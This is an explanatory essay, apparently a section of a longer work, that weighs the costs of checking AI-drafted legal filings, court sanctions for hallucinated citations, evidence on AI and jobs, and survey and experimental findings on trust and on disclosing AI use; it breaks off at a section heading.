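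The comparison leaves out the cost of checking the AI's work. The researchers acknowledge that the system isn't accurate enough to work alone and expect lawyers to review its drafts. If a review took four hours, it would cost about $1,400, and the AI would still save about $3,000. If it took twelve and a half hours, the AI would save nothing. Yuvaraj and his critics disagree about how long a review takes, and neither side has measured it across ordinary legal work.

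### What a signature means in court

In *sign-off*, a professional takes legal or professional responsibility for a piece of work. A lawyer does this for a court filing by signing it. Under the Ninth Circuit's rules, a lawyer who signs a brief confirms that she has reviewed it and is responsible for its accuracy, no matter who prepared it or how. She must also read the authorities it cites.

In *LNU v. Blanche*, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds represented three people appealing against the denial of asylum. Unlicensed law graduates at their firm wrote the legal arguments. Sethi signed the briefs, but no licensed lawyer had read the cases they cited. The opening brief relied on two cases that never existed and attributed quotations to two real opinions that don't contain them. The government's lawyers didn't point out the invented cases.

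When Rounds found the errors while preparing for the hearing, Sethi told the court they were typographical. He offered two real cases with similar names as replacements, but the judges found that these didn't support his arguments. At the hearing, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was possible. The court then found five more citations to nonexistent cases in two other briefs by Sethi, including one to a case he had already cited in the first brief.

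Toohey reports in *Orange County immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors* that in June 2026 the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. Their clients still won the appeal. The judges said the penalty might have been lighter if the lawyers had admitted using AI and apologised when they first corrected the brief.

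The judges stated that they weren't punishing the use of AI. In their view, lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a document with a made-up citation, and it generally doesn't matter whether a person or a machine made it up. The case therefore doesn't show that lawyers shouldn't use AI, though opponents of AI in court could easily cite it as proof. It doesn't support expectations of large savings either, because the judges require the signer to read every authority, and that reading is most of the cost of checking.

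Other courts and professional bodies have set out the duty in their own words:

- The American Bar Association, the largest association of US lawyers, addresses AI in its Formal Opinion 512. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, and she may check less if earlier testing gives her a reasonable basis for relying on the results.
- New York requires lawyers and parties who use AI to understand its capabilities and limits and to keep fictitious authorities out of their filings, as Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, explains.
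- Florida's rule doesn't depend on whether anyone used AI. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), everyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This includes people without a lawyer, and the sanctions can include dismissal of the case, according to the ABA Journal.

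The Ninth Circuit would have the lawyer with the better AI spend the $400 on checking even at an error rate of 1%. The American Bar Association might let her spend less if she had tested the tool on similar work, but few lawyers can run such tests.

### Counting the failures

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of invented citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. The count was 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

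Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by late October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 cases from 2026 in England and Wales with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had made up.

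Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, even if it only gave a warning, so the total of 2,334 is not the number of lawyers punished. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in the database in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587, and 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Among the lawyers' entries that gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000 and the highest was about $110,000.

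Some losses are harder to express in dollars. In a Mississippi case that Steptoe describes, both sides cited cases that AI had invented. The judge barred two of the four lawyers from her district for two years and removed all four from the case, so each client presumably had to find a new lawyer.

The calculation in the table is different for people without a lawyer. AI may be worth a great deal to them because the alternative is often no legal help at all, but checking its answers is hard because they lack the training to tell whether a case supports a point. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyses 153 accounts of using AI for legal problems, posted on Reddit. Most don't mention any checking, though a few people compared answers from several models or asked other users before they acted.

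Charlotin's quarterly case counts have fallen in 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He largely credits better AI models and tools. He may be right, but the latest counts are probably incomplete. Subtracting the four quarterly counts from the total of 2,334 leaves 944 cases from earlier years, 232 more than the database contained at the end of December. Charlotin seems to have added many older decisions late, so the recent counts may also grow. Better models could also invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, which courts are less likely to catch.

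Charlotin doesn't consider invented citations a major problem, because he thinks there aren't that many cases "all things considered". An opponent can quote his total and a supporter can quote this remark, but neither would know how often AI fails in court, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. That number is probably large. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work.

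The database doesn't settle the argument about the wrong tools either. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the lawyers' entries. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product for lawyers. General chatbots come up more often, but they also have more users.

### Consultants and doctors

Professionals outside the courts also answer for AI's mistakes, though often in a different way. Yuvaraj recounts that the consulting firm Deloitte had to refund part of its fee to the Australian government for a report with mistakes that AI had allegedly made. He also discussed the case in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, a Future Ready Lawyer podcast episode whose notes link to an October 2025 *Guardian* story about the 440,000-dollar report.

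A partial refund is a milder penalty than a suspension, and it doesn't undo any decision that officials may have based on the report. There is also usually no opposing side with a reason to check every footnote in a consultant's work, so d may well be lower than in court. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five occasions on which AI fabrications embarrassed governments.

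According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), doctors still review what AI writes because a mistake could harm a patient, and lawyers check it because sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputations make skipping the check worse for them than doing it. A doctor's review makes patients more open to AI, but how well it catches mistakes depends on the task. A doctor who has treated a patient for a week can compare an AI's discharge summary with the patient's records and her own memory, but she may need further tests to check an AI's diagnosis.

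### The person who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the reputation of the system and of the organisation that built it.

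Sethi is a poor example of this, because he could have looked up the two invented cases before he signed the brief. The idea applies better to someone who has to sign without a real chance to check. In a Delaware case, three lawyers broke professional rules with a brief that contained invented authorities. The local counsel said he had received it at the last minute, but he took responsibility for the errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. So judges can take a person's actual control into account, but the local counsel still had a violation on his record.

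This problem doesn't show up in the formula, which adds up gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person. Suppose a firm halves the time its lawyers get for each brief because AI writes the first draft. The firm or its clients benefit from the time saved, while the lawyer who signs the brief has less time to check it and may lose her licence over a mistake. A managing partner and a junior lawyer could therefore agree on the tool's error rate and still reasonably disagree about whether to use it.

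Lawyers in the early cases often said they hadn't known that AI could make things up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that invented citations are a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch, and that this bears on who is liable. After more than 2,000 cases, neither a lawyer nor the company that sold her the tool can plausibly claim to be surprised. In practice, attention stays on the lawyer. Florida's rule applies to whoever signs, and 466 of the database's 587 American entries about lawyers don't identify the tool.

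### Work that a computer can check

Checking takes people almost no effort when a computer can do it. Programmers can run a set of tests on new code in seconds, and mathematicians can write proofs in a formal language that lets a program check every step. *Closing the Loop* (2026) states the principle that generation can be probabilistic as long as verification is deterministic, meaning that an AI may guess if a reliable procedure rejects every wrong guess.

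Even a very unreliable AI is useful under these conditions. Suppose a tool produces a correct proof only once in 100 attempts, and each attempt costs 50 cents to generate and check (these figures are invented too). On average, a correct proof costs $50. The failed attempts use a little computing time but harm nobody, because the checker rejects them. A tool that was wrong 99% of the time would be worthless for court filings.

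Automatic checks also have limits. Software tests catch only the kinds of failure someone thought to test for. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

Some legal work can be checked this way too. Free Law Project, the nonprofit Hicks writes for, offers free tools that compare AI's legal work with real court records, which makes it easy to find out whether a case exists. It is much harder to check whether the case supports the argument. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested automatic checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. The best one scored 68.8% on a measure that combines how many errors a checker finds with how many of its alarms are correct. Misrepresented content was the hardest kind of error to detect. Lawyers can also reasonably read the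 same case in different ways, so some questions have no single right answer for a program to confirm.

A programmer's tests catch most of a model's failures before they matter, while a lawyer has to find them by reading. The two could therefore use the same model, see it fail equally often and form opposite opinions of it, which is one reason technical users tend to think more highly of AI.

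## Employment: who expects to gain and who expects to pay

A lawyer who distrusts AI because it invents cases would probably think better of a model that didn't. But a more capable model can also make workers think worse of AI, because the skill that a buyer or employer welcomes may threaten the job of the person who does the task now.

### An illustrator, a publisher and a reader

In a hypothetical case, a small publisher pays an illustrator $800 for a book cover. It takes her 20 hours, so she earns $40 an hour. Then she starts trying out ideas with an AI that makes good rough sketches but can't produce a finished cover. She now finishes in 16 hours and earns $50 an hour. The publisher pays the same as before, and the reader still gets a cover drawn by the illustrator. This is augmentation, and all three can be content with it.

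A year later the AI can make finished covers. The publisher thinks they are nearly as good as hers, and each one costs him $100, including his own time. He saves $700 a book. She loses an $800 commission and has 16 free hours, which earn her money only if another client hires her. The reader pays the same price for the book and may like the cover less if he finds out that AI made it.

A publisher and an illustrator agree that AI can now make a good cover, which pleases him but alarms her because it could replace her. Showing her ten excellent AI covers to win her over would only give her more reason to oppose AI. News that AI still draws hands badly would reassure her, although a client may replace her with AI even if it does the job badly.

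A better AI can also bring her more work. Suppose it lets her finish a cover in five hours and she charges $250. If the publisher still wants one picture per book, her income from each book falls from $800 to $250. If the lower price persuades him to order four per book, she earns $1,000 for the same 20 hours. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, describes the same opposing effects across the economy. AI can replace workers, but it can also increase the demand for labour by making them more productive. Empirical studies can't yet determine the total effect.

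How much customers gain from AI depends partly on whether firms pass on their savings. Genre and Parpais report on a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Over the next three years, the firms expected larger productivity gains from AI and moderately fewer jobs, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If the firms are right, customers will save little, though they may get better products or ones that were previously too expensive to make.

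### Fear for the country and fear for one's own job

In June 2026, 71% of American adults told Pew Research Center that AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference and 14% weren't sure. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among people under 30, from 61% to 73%, which put them about level with people aged 30 to 64. The share was lowest, at 63%, among people aged 65 and over, most of whom are retired or close to retirement.

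*The Meaning of Work in the AI Age*, published in October 2026 by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found even more pessimism about the country, with 83% of adults expecting AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. But half of workers were extremely or very confident that they could adapt their skills to changing demands in their current job. Similarly, 52% of all adults agreed that AI will leave most workers with little control over their futures, while 40% of workers were extremely or very confident that they could control their own career path.

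People can expect the country to lose jobs and expect to keep their own without contradicting themselves. If AI did away with one job in ten over 20 years, Pew's 71% would be right and most of them would still have work. Some of the confidence may be wishful thinking, but not everyone who expects job losses is afraid of losing their own job. A retired teacher, for example, may oppose AI because she expects it to harm her grandchildren.

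### A one-in-five chance

In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers how likely they were to lose their own jobs to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. It was 25% among those who use AI at work and 18% among those who don't.

The researchers ran six surveys between December 2024 and March 2026, with 25,146 respondents in total, but they asked all workers this question only in the last one. In the earlier surveys, they either asked only people who used AI at work or left the question out.

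The average also poorly reflects what a typical worker thinks. Among workers who don't use AI, 53% put their risk below 5%, as did 40% of those who do. The typical non-user therefore sees almost no risk, and a minority with much higher estimates raises the average to 18%.

These answers are hard to reconcile with what workers say about job loss in general. In 2024, workers told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that they had a 13% chance, on average, of losing their job for any reason within a year. At that rate, the chance over two years would be about 24%. Unless workers have become much more pessimistic since then, AI alone would have to account for most of the job losses they expect. Some respondents probably chose a number to express unease rather than to make a forecast.

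Still, the answers vary sensibly with how much people use AI and what they use it for. Among people in the same broad occupational group and of similar age, sex, race and education, someone who uses AI for ten more hours a week puts the risk 3.2 percentage points higher. Of the less fearful half of AI users, 48.5% use it for writing, compared with 33.9% of the more fearful half. The more fearful half are more likely to use it for programming (16.9% against 12.8%) and for designing technology (18.9% against 12.9%).

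Hartley and colleagues think workers learn about the risk to their jobs by using AI. Someone who has it polish her reports sees it as a helper, while a programmer who watches it write the code she is paid to write sees it as a replacement. But worry could also lead workers to use AI more. In Elon University's survey, 30% of those who use chatbots and similar tools at work said feeling they must keep up was an extremely or very important reason for doing so.

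### Vacancies and layoffs so far

Hartley and colleagues also looked for signs that AI had already reduced vacancies or increased layoffs. They began with each occupation's *exposure*, meaning how many of its tasks AI could do or greatly speed up. The scores they used depend on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. They then compared occupations before and after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, using this equation:

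outcome = occupation + month + β × exposure × after + error

The outcome might be the number of job postings (on a logarithmic scale) in one occupation in one month. "Occupation" accounts for lasting differences between occupations, and "month" accounts for anything that affects all occupations at once, such as a general slowdown. "After" is 0 through November 2022 and 1 from December onwards, so β measures the extra change in exposed occupations since ChatGPT. If postings fell by 12% in a highly exposed occupation and by 10% in an unexposed one (invented figures), only the extra two points would count as a possible effect of AI. The method assumes that without ChatGPT, postings in both occupations would have changed at the same rate. It can't detect an effect that is the same in every occupation.

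For every additional ten percentage points of an occupation's workers expected to use AI, given its exposure, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 3%. The share of workers moving from a job into unemployment each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, on a base of about 1.1%. Neither change is statistically significant.

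These figures rule out the mass displacement that many people fear, but not a smaller effect. The margin of error for moves into unemployment reaches 0.37 points, and an increase of that size would mean about a third more people losing their jobs each month.

One version of the analysis did find a large effect. When the researchers measured exposure with a score from the AI company Anthropic, postings fell by a statistically significant 11% for every ten points. They distrust this result because the score relies largely on how people use AI, and firms that are already cutting back may push their staff to use AI more. That is a good reason for caution, but a score based on actual use may also be better at identifying the jobs where AI is doing the work.

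Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers' fears "are not borne out", though "not yet borne out" would be fairer. Their job postings data end in February 2025 and their unemployment data in November 2025, but the workers they surveyed in March 2026 were guessing about the period up to March 2028. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the workers are mistaken or early.

Workers' reports also suggest small effects so far. In *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, Dixon describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% had earned a promotion related to AI. Everyone in the sample had a job, so the 3% leaves out anyone who lost work to AI and was still looking. Some people may also not know why they lost their job. Amazon, Microsoft, IBM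 and several other large companies have cited AI as a reason for layoffs since 2025, and workers who follow the news will have heard of those cuts even if they barely show in national statistics.

### Young workers

Layoff figures don't include people who were never hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs of this in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their sample tracks the same firms up to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and followed employment in each age group from November 2022.

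Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

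But total employment in the sample rose by about 6% over the same period, and even in the most exposed fifth it rose by about 4%. The table shows that losses and gains among the young nearly cancel out.

| Workers aged 22–25 | Share of the age group's jobs, November 2022 | Change by June 2026 | Effect on the age group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57% | −11% | −6 points |
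| Three least exposed fifths | 43% | +10% | +4 points |
| All | 100% | −2% | −2 points |

The loss almost disappears in the sample as a whole. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so those in exposed occupations are at most about 6% of it. When a group that size shrinks by 11%, total employment falls by about 0.6%, which growth elsewhere easily offsets. People who say AI has caused no widespread job losses and people who say young workers are losing out can therefore both cite this study correctly.

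Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap comes from reduced hiring. Workers in the exposed occupations have not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022. This fits the finding by Hartley and colleagues that layoffs haven't risen significantly. The vacancy figures in Hartley and colleagues' study combine all ages, so they could miss a shift from hiring graduates to hiring experienced people. An established programmer can truthfully say that nobody on her team has lost a job to AI, while a graduate whose applications to that team went unanswered blames AI.

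How people use AI also matters. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly have AI do the task for them, judging by a sample of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Occupations where people mainly use AI to support their own work didn't show the same pattern, and older workers' employment in them even rose slightly. The researchers suggest that AI can easily replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, but not knowledge that comes from experience.

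### Is AI the cause?

Iscenko and Millet (2026) responded to an earlier version of the payroll study. They accept that young workers in these fields are struggling, but they think the argument that AI is responsible is flawed. The newer version addresses some possible objections by showing that the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for remote work or for how strongly rising interest rates affect an occupation.

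The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. Employment of young workers diverged by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks this gap to about 9 points, which is no longer clearly different from zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons other than AI, but if AI replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. Some of the trends also started to diverge before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers say they can't yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause.

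Similar evidence comes from France, where a young person's prospects depend heavily on getting a permanent contract. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the French central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

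Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in office occupations fell 28% and argues that jobs people can do from home are the easiest to automate. In the American payroll data, however, controlling for remote work reduces the gap only slightly.

Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI is to blame for the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. One way to test this is to look at jobs with little exposure to AI. If youth hiring has fallen there too, employers must have another reason for hiring fewer young people, and that reason may also apply to jobs that are more exposed to AI.

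Another Canadian study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. It grew less for employees aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. The researchers couldn't tell whether recent trends reflect AI or other factors, such as the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change or trade tensions with the United States.

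The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment for workers in occupations exposed to AI has risen since 2019 relative to other workers, mainly because those without a job take longer to find one. But 2019 was three years before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't explain all of the increase.

Together, these studies make it fairly clear that any damage so far has fallen on people looking for a first job rather than on those who already have one. They are much less clear about how much of it AI has caused. It would be unreasonable to expect either that uncertainty or the national average to reassure a 23-year-old who can't find work as a programmer.

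### What workers would hand over

Workers want to give up some of their tasks. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks done on a computer. Workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. After considering whether they enjoyed a task and whether they might lose their job, they rated how much they would want an AI to do it for them completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

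The average rating was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Few tasks produced strong feelings, with about 7% averaging 4 or more and about 6% averaging 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work, which workers gave in 69% of the responses that favoured automation at least moderately.

In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of the tasks averaged above 3. Some of these workers still welcomed AI for tedious parts of the job. One wanted it to make the workflow less repetitive but added, "No content creation." Another would use it to manage projects but never to replace artists. The invented illustrator would probably agree, since she was happy with the AI that made rough sketches but not with the one that made covers.

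Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate how well AI could already do each task. These ratings were only weakly correlated with what workers wanted (0.17), so whether AI can do a task is a poor guide to whether workers want to hand it over. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks where they worried about their jobs (−0.22).

The question was about an AI that does a task *for* workers, which suggests that they keep their jobs and decide what to do with the time they save. An employer might prefer to pay for fewer hours. Although the researchers prompted people to consider job loss, the 46.1% is better evidence of which tasks workers find tiresome than of support for automation when the employer decides how to use the saved time. The answers also date from early 2025, when AI could do much less by itself.

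AI may be best suited to the tasks workers would most like to keep. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers to rate 171 familiar tasks on qualities that make work meaningful. Workers associated the tasks more exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal contact and awareness of other people's emotions. A task counts as exposed if AI could do it or speed it up substantially, so exposed tasks won't necessarily disappear. For example, an illustrator might enjoy drawing more with a good tool, or she might spend her days correcting an AI's drawings.

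### More than a wage

Elon University's October survey suggests that many people would lose more than income if they lost their jobs to AI. Among workers, 70% said paid work is extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, 64% said the same about their personal identity, and 81% about their role in the family. Sixty-five percent of adults agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful.

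The last question is conditional, so people could agree with it without expecting the condition to be met. But 62% also expected most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling, and 68% expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle. People who had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past week were almost as likely to expect a net loss of jobs (80%) as adults overall (83%).

Two-thirds of these workers were already comfortable using AI at work or would welcome it with more training. Pride in doing a job well can evidently make people want AI as well as fear it. Among the workers who used it on the job, 46% said that doing their work better was an extremely or very important reason, while 22% said the same of a possible raise or promotion.

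Economists often note that if AI creates more wealth than it destroys, the winners could compensate the losers. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 59% of adults want the wealth from AI shared widely. The publisher could pay the illustrator $400 for each cover she no longer draws and still be $300 better off. If she mainly missed the money, a large enough payment would end her objection. But if she mainly missed drawing covers that people see in bookshops, she might take the money and oppose his use of AI just as firmly.

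## Trust: in the system, in its user and in the companies

The illustrator might also refuse the $400 because she doubts the publisher would keep paying it. Her doubt would be about the publisher, not the quality of the AI's covers. Similarly, people who say they don't trust AI are often thinking of a person or an organisation. They may doubt that the system's output is reliable, that the person using it has been honest and careful, or that the companies that build AI and the governments that regulate it will act well.

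Suppose a doctor uses an AI tool to look for tumours in scans. One patient may have good reason to think the tool misses very few, but suspect that the doctor is in a hurry and copies its findings into her file without looking at the scan himself. A second may have trusted the same doctor for ten years but know nothing about the tool. A third may trust both but expect the company that makes the tool to sell her scans. All three could tell a pollster that they don't trust AI in medicine, but a study of the tool's accuracy would help only the second.

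*Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* found that 86.2% of surveyed patients trusted healthcare institutions, while 49% had little or no familiarity with AI. In interviews, patients tended to trust the doctor rather than the software. One said AI should "remain a tool that supports the physician".

A doctor who uses AI may lose some of that trust, though. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, Chen and Cui randomly assigned American adults to read about a doctor who used AI, one who explicitly didn't, or one whose description didn't mention AI. The study had 1,762 participants, according to *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*. They trusted the doctor most when he explicitly didn't use AI and least when he used it extensively, and they were also less willing to seek help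 from a doctor who used it. The distrust was much the same across parties, ages and levels of education, although Chen and Cui had expected a stronger reaction from Republicans.

Heart patients in the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* generally said the opposite, that their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change. Some would even think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new technology. They were talking about doctors they had known, often for years, while Chen and Cui's participants judged an imaginary stranger, so both results could be right. The heart patients may also have been wrong about how they would react, since nobody tested them.

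### Why people use what they distrust

Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey came closest to measuring trust in AI's answers with a question about how informed people feel. Among American adults, 28% think chatbots help keep them informed and 5% think chatbots make them less informed. Among chatbot users, nearly six in ten feel better informed and about one in ten feels worse informed. Most users evidently find the answers reliable enough to be of some use.

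Many people also use AI while expecting harm from it. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. At least 31% must therefore have said both.

People use AI they distrust partly because the use and the distrust concern different things. Someone who worries about her data can still believe an AI summary of a museum's opening hours. She can also use an answer she only half believes if she can easily check it or if a mistake would do little harm. And people hardly have to decide to read AI summaries, because search engines put them at the top of the page. That may be why more people read AI summaries than use chatbots.

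These reasons apply less to the 20% of adults who use chatbots for medical advice, which can be risky to follow and hard to check. Some may only be preparing for an appointment, and others may have no doctor they can easily ask, but Pew's question doesn't distinguish between them.

Not using AI isn't a reliable sign of distrust. Among adults who don't use chatbots, Pew Research Center found that six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than gave privacy or accuracy. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) compares Denmark, where use of generative AI is already widespread, with Romania, where it is lower, and finds similar levels of trust. A company's user numbers are therefore not reliable evidence of public trust.

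### How far proof of quality helps

People become more willing to rely on AI when they can see that its output is good. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* examined whether people preferred advice from GPT-4 on ethical dilemmas. They preferred it for 27% of the dilemmas at first, for 47% once the quality of the advice was evident, and for 53.7% when the source was also hidden. Evidence of quality made a much bigger difference than hiding the source, but the roughly seven points gained by hiding it reflect resistance that had nothing to do with what the advice said.

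A stated accuracy rate may be less convincing than the advice itself. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine* also describes an earlier experiment in which Longoni and colleagues offered people a free diagnosis of their stress levels. The accuracy information was identical, but 40% signed up when a human clinician would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% when a computer would. Some people may not have believed the accuracy figure for the computer. Others may have believed it but wanted to talk to a person, or worried about where their answers would end up.

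### The cost of admitting it

In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published 13 experiments on how people judge someone who admits to using AI. More than 5,000 people took part, among them students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Each experiment compared trust in someone who disclosed using AI with trust in someone who didn't, in situations that ranged from grading to writing a job application. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

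- Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. It fell even among participants who often used AI themselves, though the drop was slightly smaller for participants who viewed technology positively.

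Trust fell furthest when somebody else revealed the AI use, for instance after running an AI detector. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) therefore suggests that disclosure may be the better policy in the long run. That depends on the chance of getting caught. If the professor loses 16% of his students' trust by telling them and would lose 30% (an invented figure) if they found out, he loses less trust on average by keeping quiet unless the chance of discovery is above about 53%. Students can't tell whether a professor who never mentions AI avoids it or has decided to hide his use, so the penalty falls on professors who disclose theirs.

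It is odd that admitting to AI use lowers trust, since the admission is honest. Schilke and Reimann argue that people expect a human to do certain kinds of work, so handing that work to AI looks improper. They examined this more closely in a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (*Social Psychology Quarterly*, 2026). They first asked people about a manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. The 76 people who objected said, among other things, that the practice was unusual, that the manager was taking the easy route, and that it was insincere. One complained that she was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology", which expresses distrust of both the manager and the system. Schilke and Reimann disclosed that they had ChatGPT score these answers and then reviewed the scores themselves.

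In the experiment that followed, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half of them saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their trust in him averaged 2.38, compared with 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI. The 15% drop is close to the earlier results, but with so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.8 points. The researchers repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. Many people would expect a boss to choose his own words when dismissing someone, so the result may not apply to a routine memo.

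Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) also report a clear "AI penalty", both for messages AI wrote entirely and for those it only helped with. In journalism, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers found articles with an AI label less trustworthy, even though they judged them accurate and fair. Naming the articles' sources reduced this distrust, perhaps because readers could then see where the information came from.

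### When nobody minds

The penalty doesn't appear everywhere. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) tested it with real money instead of imagined situations. In two experiments with 1,637 Americans, one player read a short message from another and decided how many points to send, up to ten. The researchers tripled the points, and the writer then chose how many to return. Each point was worth ten cents, so sending more meant trusting the writer more. Some writers had an AI that suggested text as they typed.

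In the first experiment, some readers knew that the writer could use AI, some knew that the writer couldn't, and the rest knew only that the writer might be able to. All three groups sent about the same number of points. In the second experiment, messages written without AI brought in slightly more points, but whether readers knew about the AI made no difference. Writers who used AI won about as much trust in less time.

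This is good evidence that people don't automatically punish the use of AI, but the game was very different from grading or dismissing someone. The players were strangers who dealt with each other once, and no writer had a professional duty to do the work personally. The researchers had also given the writers the AI, and Purcell and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made it seem more legitimate.

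Programmers also don't seem to mind when colleagues use AI, at least where AI has become normal. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) found that code reviewers rated colleagues no lower for disclosing AI use in the note accompanying a code change. The result was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as one Gai and colleagues had found earlier among other reviewers. Only 41% of those earlier reviewers had adopted AI, and the ones who had imposed almost no penalty.

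This seems to contradict Schilke and Reimann, who found a penalty even among frequent users. Both results could hold, since a student can use AI every day and still think her professor should read her essay himself. The penalty may depend on whether the people involved accept AI for that particular job, and Schilke and Reimann do recommend building workplaces where its use is normal. Reviewers can also judge the code directly, so they have less need to rely on the person who submitted it, while a patient usually can't judge a scan.

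The evidence doesn't yet show how far these findings apply outside a few countries. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust*, the main disclosure experiments used American, Dutch and British samples. The paper also reports that the effect of disclosure in advertising was positive in some cases and negative in others.

### Companies, their leaders and the government

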